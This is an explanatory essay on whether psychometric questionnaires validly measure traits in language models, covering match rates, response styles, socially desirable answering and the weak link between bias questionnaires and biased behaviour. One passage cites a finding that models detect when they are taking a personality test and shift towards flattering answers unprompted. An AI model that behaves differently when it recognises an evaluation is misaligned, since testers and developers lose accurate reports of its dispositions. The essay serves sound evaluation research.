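Neither the correlation between the true scores nor the square root of the other measure's reliability can be greater than 1, so the questionnaire's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, the highest possible correlation is 0.80. Validity can therefore be higher than reliability, as when a test with a reliability of 0.64 correlates with behaviour at 0.75. People sometimes misquote the rule as "validity can't exceed reliability".

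Reliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else, but high reliability doesn't guarantee a strong correlation. A tape measure gives very reliable head circumferences, so this limit would allow them to correlate almost perfectly with intelligence, but they don't. The attenuation formula also shows that random error moves a correlation towards zero but can't change its sign.

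A match rate can't replace reliability in this rule, because reliability describes how well a test separates the members of a population, while a match rate describes how often one respondent repeats a result. In the earlier example, where respondents had success rates of 0.72 or 0.28 per item, each had an expected match rate of 0.60, but a 20-item test had a reliability of 0.83. The maximum validity is therefore √0.83, or 0.91. A tester who used the match rate instead would get 0.77 and wrongly dismiss a validity of 0.85 as impossible.

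The match rate can also make the highest possible validity look too high. If all the models in a study give the same answers as each other on both forms, their scores don't differ and so can't correlate with anything. But the match rate is 1.00, so the formula seems to allow perfect validity.

### What else produces a high match rate

A fixed response style can produce perfect agreement, which is how Mistral-7b could have a match rate of 1.00 while passing only 5% of the false-belief stories. Researchers can easily mistake such a style for a trait. Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b both averaged exactly 3.00 on extraversion and on neuroticism with no variation, so they gave the neutral answer to every item on those two traits. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe both models' personality scores as having human-level stability, because their ratings within a trait varied little.

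Memorisation has a similar effect, because a model may recognise a light paraphrase and repeat the answer it learned for the original item.

A developer may also have trained the model to give a stock answer on a topic. A model that has learned to reject disparaging statements about women will probably reject paraphrases of them too. The disposition is then real and stable, and the developer intended it, but it may not extend to tasks in which nobody makes a disparaging statement.

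Socially desirable answering is harder to detect. The respondent chooses the answer that makes the best impression, accurate or not. A paraphrase keeps a statement about as flattering as it was, so a model that rates statements by how good they sound will rate both versions alike. Reversing the wording doesn't expose the habit either. The model would give 5 to "I respect others" and 1 to "I don't respect others", and after the tester reverse-scores the second rating, both are 5.

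*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how far models can shift their scores in this way. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered as 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles, both when told to be as honest as possible and when told to make a really good impression. The measure was the average shift in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. That ratio can be large even when the average shift is small, if nearly every persona shifts by a similar amount.

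When Okada and colleagues had nine models rate 60 statements one at a time, the scores for all five traits shifted significantly in the flattering direction in every model, making 45 significant shifts. They then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs, matching statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and their ratings of a separate set of adjectives correlated with people's at 0.95. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. The model had to indicate which statement was more accurate, so it couldn't fully claim both. With these pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were still significant.

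The paired format reduced the problem, but some models still shifted noticeably. With 50 personas and a strict correction for multiple tests, a shift smaller than about half a standard deviation would not have been significant (calculated here). The pairs also recovered the personas' assigned profiles somewhat less accurately, although most correlations with those profiles were 0.50 or higher. Okada and colleagues note that this comparison put the paired format at a disadvantage, because it collected only 30 answers while the other format collected 60.

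Instructing a model to make a good impression shows that it can improve its profile on request, not that it does so unprompted. Okada and colleagues cite a more worrying finding by Salecha and colleagues, that models detect when they are taking a personality test and shift towards desirable answers without any instruction. A model that did this on every form would have a high match rate, and a tester could easily mistake the result for an agreeable and conscientious character.

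Each of these explanations calls for a different second test:

| Rival explanation | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the same place in the list | Reordered options |
| Always choosing the midpoint | Items with an obvious extreme answer, such as "Paris is in France" |
| Memorised answers | New items on the same construct |
| Socially desirable answers | Pairs of equally desirable statements |
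| A trained stock answer on the topic | A task that involves the attribute without naming it |

### What else produces a low match rate

A low match rate may occur because the second form isn't equivalent to the first, in which case the model may have answered two different questions consistently. It may also occur because the model has no strong preference between the options. Near-indifference can be a stable attitude, but it can look like instability in the match rate, especially when the scale has no midpoint.

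Suppose that a model's attitude to every item lies exactly between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree" on a six-point scale numbered from 0 to 5, so it has to choose 2 or 3 and chooses each half the time. Its expected match rate is 0.50, but its average score on a 22-item questionnaire will nearly always be close to 2.5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.11 (calculated here). It would be fair to describe this model as neutral, and the low match rate would not be evidence against that description.

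The distribution of the answers shows whether a model is indifferent or has a more serious problem. An indifferent model moves between neighbouring options, but a model with the same match rate may switch between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", which is not a neutral position.

### Sexism, racism and morality in 17 models

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports both agreement between forms and evidence on validity for three established questionnaires. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 items on hostile sexism (such as "Women are too easily offended") and benevolent sexism, which idealises women but treats them as dependent on men. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight items on attitudes to Black people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

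The 17 models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model took the original questionnaires and three altered forms five times each. Agreement was measured by the choice-level match rate, the share of answers that stayed exactly the same. The averages below are calculated here from the published results for each model.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality | Lowest result for one model |
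|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.33 (Gemma 3 4B, racism) |
| Reversed answer options | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.00 (Gemma 3 1B, racism) |
| Colon changed to question mark | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.61 (Gemma 3 1B, morality) |

The researchers judged reliability acceptable for the reworded items but low for the reversed options. The averages for the two changes are almost the same, so the verdicts differ mostly because the researchers used different standards. For rewording, the standard was the consistency of the study's human participants (144 after exclusions). Models fell below the human range only on the racism scale: Gemma 3 1B and 4B in every run, Llama 3.1 8B in three runs and Centaur in one. For reversed options, the standard was perfect agreement, because earlier studies had found that reversing a scale has little effect on people.

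Perfect agreement between the original and reversed scales is a severe standard, because people asked to use a six-point scale twice would probably change some answers whatever the order. The researchers didn't give their human participants the reversed scales. They did have a human range for rewording, but it was wide enough to include Llama 3.3 70B, which kept only 41% of its answers on sexism. Both verdicts are therefore hard to interpret without the underlying numbers.

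When the options were reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on sexism, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on racism. A model choosing at random among six options would keep about 17%. But Qwen 2.5 7B wasn't answering at random, since it kept 98% of its answers when only the punctuation changed. The order of the options evidently decided most of its answers.

Gemma 3 1B is the most extreme case. On the racism scale, it kept all its answers when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed. This is the pattern to expect from a model that chooses an option by its position in the list and ignores its meaning. A tester who varied only the punctuation would have reported perfect reliability.

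On the racism scale, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70% of its answers after rewording, 70% after reversal and 64% after the change of punctuation. When such different changes have similar effects, the most likely cause is ordinary variation between runs. Measuring how often answers agree across repeated runs of the unaltered questionnaire would show whether that is the cause here.

The researchers then tested validity in two ways. They first checked whether scores on different questionnaires correlate across models as they do across people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, support for authority with benevolent sexism at 0.43, and support for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. All three correlations had the expected sign, which the researchers take as confirmation that the tests have convergent validity.

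That conclusion is too strong. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant on a two-sided test, and several of the models come from the same family. More importantly, the correlations are between different attributes measured by the same method. If some models had learned to give more socially approved answers than others, they would score lower on sexism and racism and higher on fairness, which could produce correlations with the same signs.

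The second test compared the questionnaires with behaviour in tasks where the attribute should matter. Centaur couldn't follow the instructions for these tasks, which left 16 models.

| Attribute | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Writing reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations | Difference in the use of stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommending neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who say they are white or Black | Gap in income, rents, poverty and similar indicators between the neighbourhoods recommended |
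| Morality | Advising on 227 everyday dilemmas | Share of advice that supports a given moral foundation |

For sexism and racism, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models with lower scores tended to show more of the behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low score for sexism but the highest score for stereotyped language in its letters. For the moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

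Random error in the behaviour measures can't explain this. The letter scores varied about as much between runs of one model as between models, but each model did every task five times, and averaging the runs removes most of that error. Across the 16 models, the reliability of the average scores is about 0.83 for the letters and 0.99 for the neighbourhoods (calculated here). By the square-root rule, their correlations with the questionnaires could be as high as 0.91 and 0.99. Random error also can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

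But the behaviour measures also have validity problems. The letters are scored by counting words in five categories and comparing how common each category is in letters for women and for men. A score of 1 should mean no difference. As printed, the list of stereotypically female "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose a model wrote the same 300-word letter for both candidates, changing only the name and pronouns. If the woman's letter contained "her" 12 times, the man's contained "his" ten times and "him" twice, and each had six other communal words, the overall score would be 1.27 instead of 1 (calculated here). The published scores run from 1.42 to 1.75, so pronouns may account for a good part of their distance from 1. Pronouns may also account for some of the differences between models, since some models repeat the candidate's name more often than others.

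The neighbourhood task depends on knowledge as well as bias. A model that can't tell a rich neighbourhood from a poor one will recommend similar places to everyone. Gemma 3 1B had a gap of only 0.01 between white and Black users. For the four Qwen 2.5 models, the gap rose with size: 0.86, 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21. The researchers noticed that larger models tended to do worse on this task while scoring lower for racism on the questionnaire. Size could explain the negative correlation if larger models know more about cities and have learned to give more acceptable answers to questions about race.

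The researchers suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics trigger safety training that a request for a letter or a list of neighbourhoods does not. This is plausible, and it would mean that the questionnaires measure something real, namely how the models respond to openly prejudiced statements. Even then, the questionnaire fails as a predictor. A developer who used it to choose the least biased model for housing advice would tend to choose one of the worst.

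### What instability counts against

The parallel-forms check is still useful because a low match rate can undermine the claim that a questionnaire measures a trait, even though a high one can't establish it. If a trait governs a model's answers and two forms are equivalent, the answers should mostly agree. When they don't, and the model isn't merely indifferent, something other than the trait is determining many of them. The tester then has good reason not to report the score as a trait, whatever the cause.

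The check would have caught real mistakes. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a study in which Takemoto found that GPT models, much like humans, preferred to save more lives and to save people over animals. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the models' moral preferences reversed. Moral values do not depend on such labels under any theory. Testing the models' behaviour would have been premature, because they had no settled preferences to compare it with.

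The check also takes little effort. A second form of the Big Five Inventory requires only 44 more short answers from the model, and nobody has to design a new task or decide what counts as extraverted behaviour. A tester can run the check before trying anything more difficult.

Cost is a poor reason to stop there, however. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, all the output from the two Gemini models, for both the questionnaires and the behaviour tasks, cost $59.28. Designing a good behaviour task is the hard part, as the pronouns in the word list show.

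*From Prompts to Constructs* argues that the burden of evidence should grow with the ambition of the research. A high choice-level match rate across several forms is most of the evidence a tester needs to claim that "this model rejects these eight statements about race, however they are worded", but only a small part of the evidence needed to claim that "this model is not racist".

### Evidence that would support validity

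*From Prompts to Constructs* lists five kinds of evidence that testers use to support an interpretation of a score. The first is content evidence, which concerns whether the items cover the whole attribute. A test of moral reasoning made up only of trolley problems would leave out most of morality. Another kind, response-process evidence, concerns how the respondent arrives at an answer. For a language model, match rates can contribute to this evidence by helping to rule out causes such as memorised items and a preference for a position in the list.

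Evidence on internal structure shows whether the items group together as the theory expects. In people, answers to the Big Five Inventory form five clusters. Peereboom and colleagues and Sühr and colleagues looked for the human clusters in language models' answers to personality tests and found arbitrary groupings instead. Such analyses need a population of respondents, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* left them out because nobody has settled what a proper sample of language models would be. High correlations between items can also mislead, because if a model endorses everything that sounds good, the items will appear to measure one attribute very consistently.

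The most obvious gap in match rates as evidence of validity is that they don't show how questionnaire scores relate to other variables. A tester could measure extraversion through a questionnaire, several vignettes and the model's behaviour in long conversations, and do the same for a trait that should be unrelated. There would be a good case for validity if the three measures of extraversion agreed with one another more than with measures of the other trait. The tester should write down the expected results beforehand, because almost any pattern of correlations can seem sensible afterwards.

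Testers also have to consider the consequences of using a score. A falsely low sexism score could lead a company to use a model's reference letters without checking them.

Researchers could also run a test on language models that would be impractical or unethical with people. They could train copies of a model to behave in a more or less sexist way in one set of tasks, without using anything that resembles the questionnaire, and then give all the copies the questionnaire. If the scores rose and fell with the behaviour, that would be direct evidence that the questionnaire meets Borsboom and colleagues' condition that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. If the behaviour changed and the scores did not, the questionnaire would be measuring something else, even if every copy had a match rate of 1.00.
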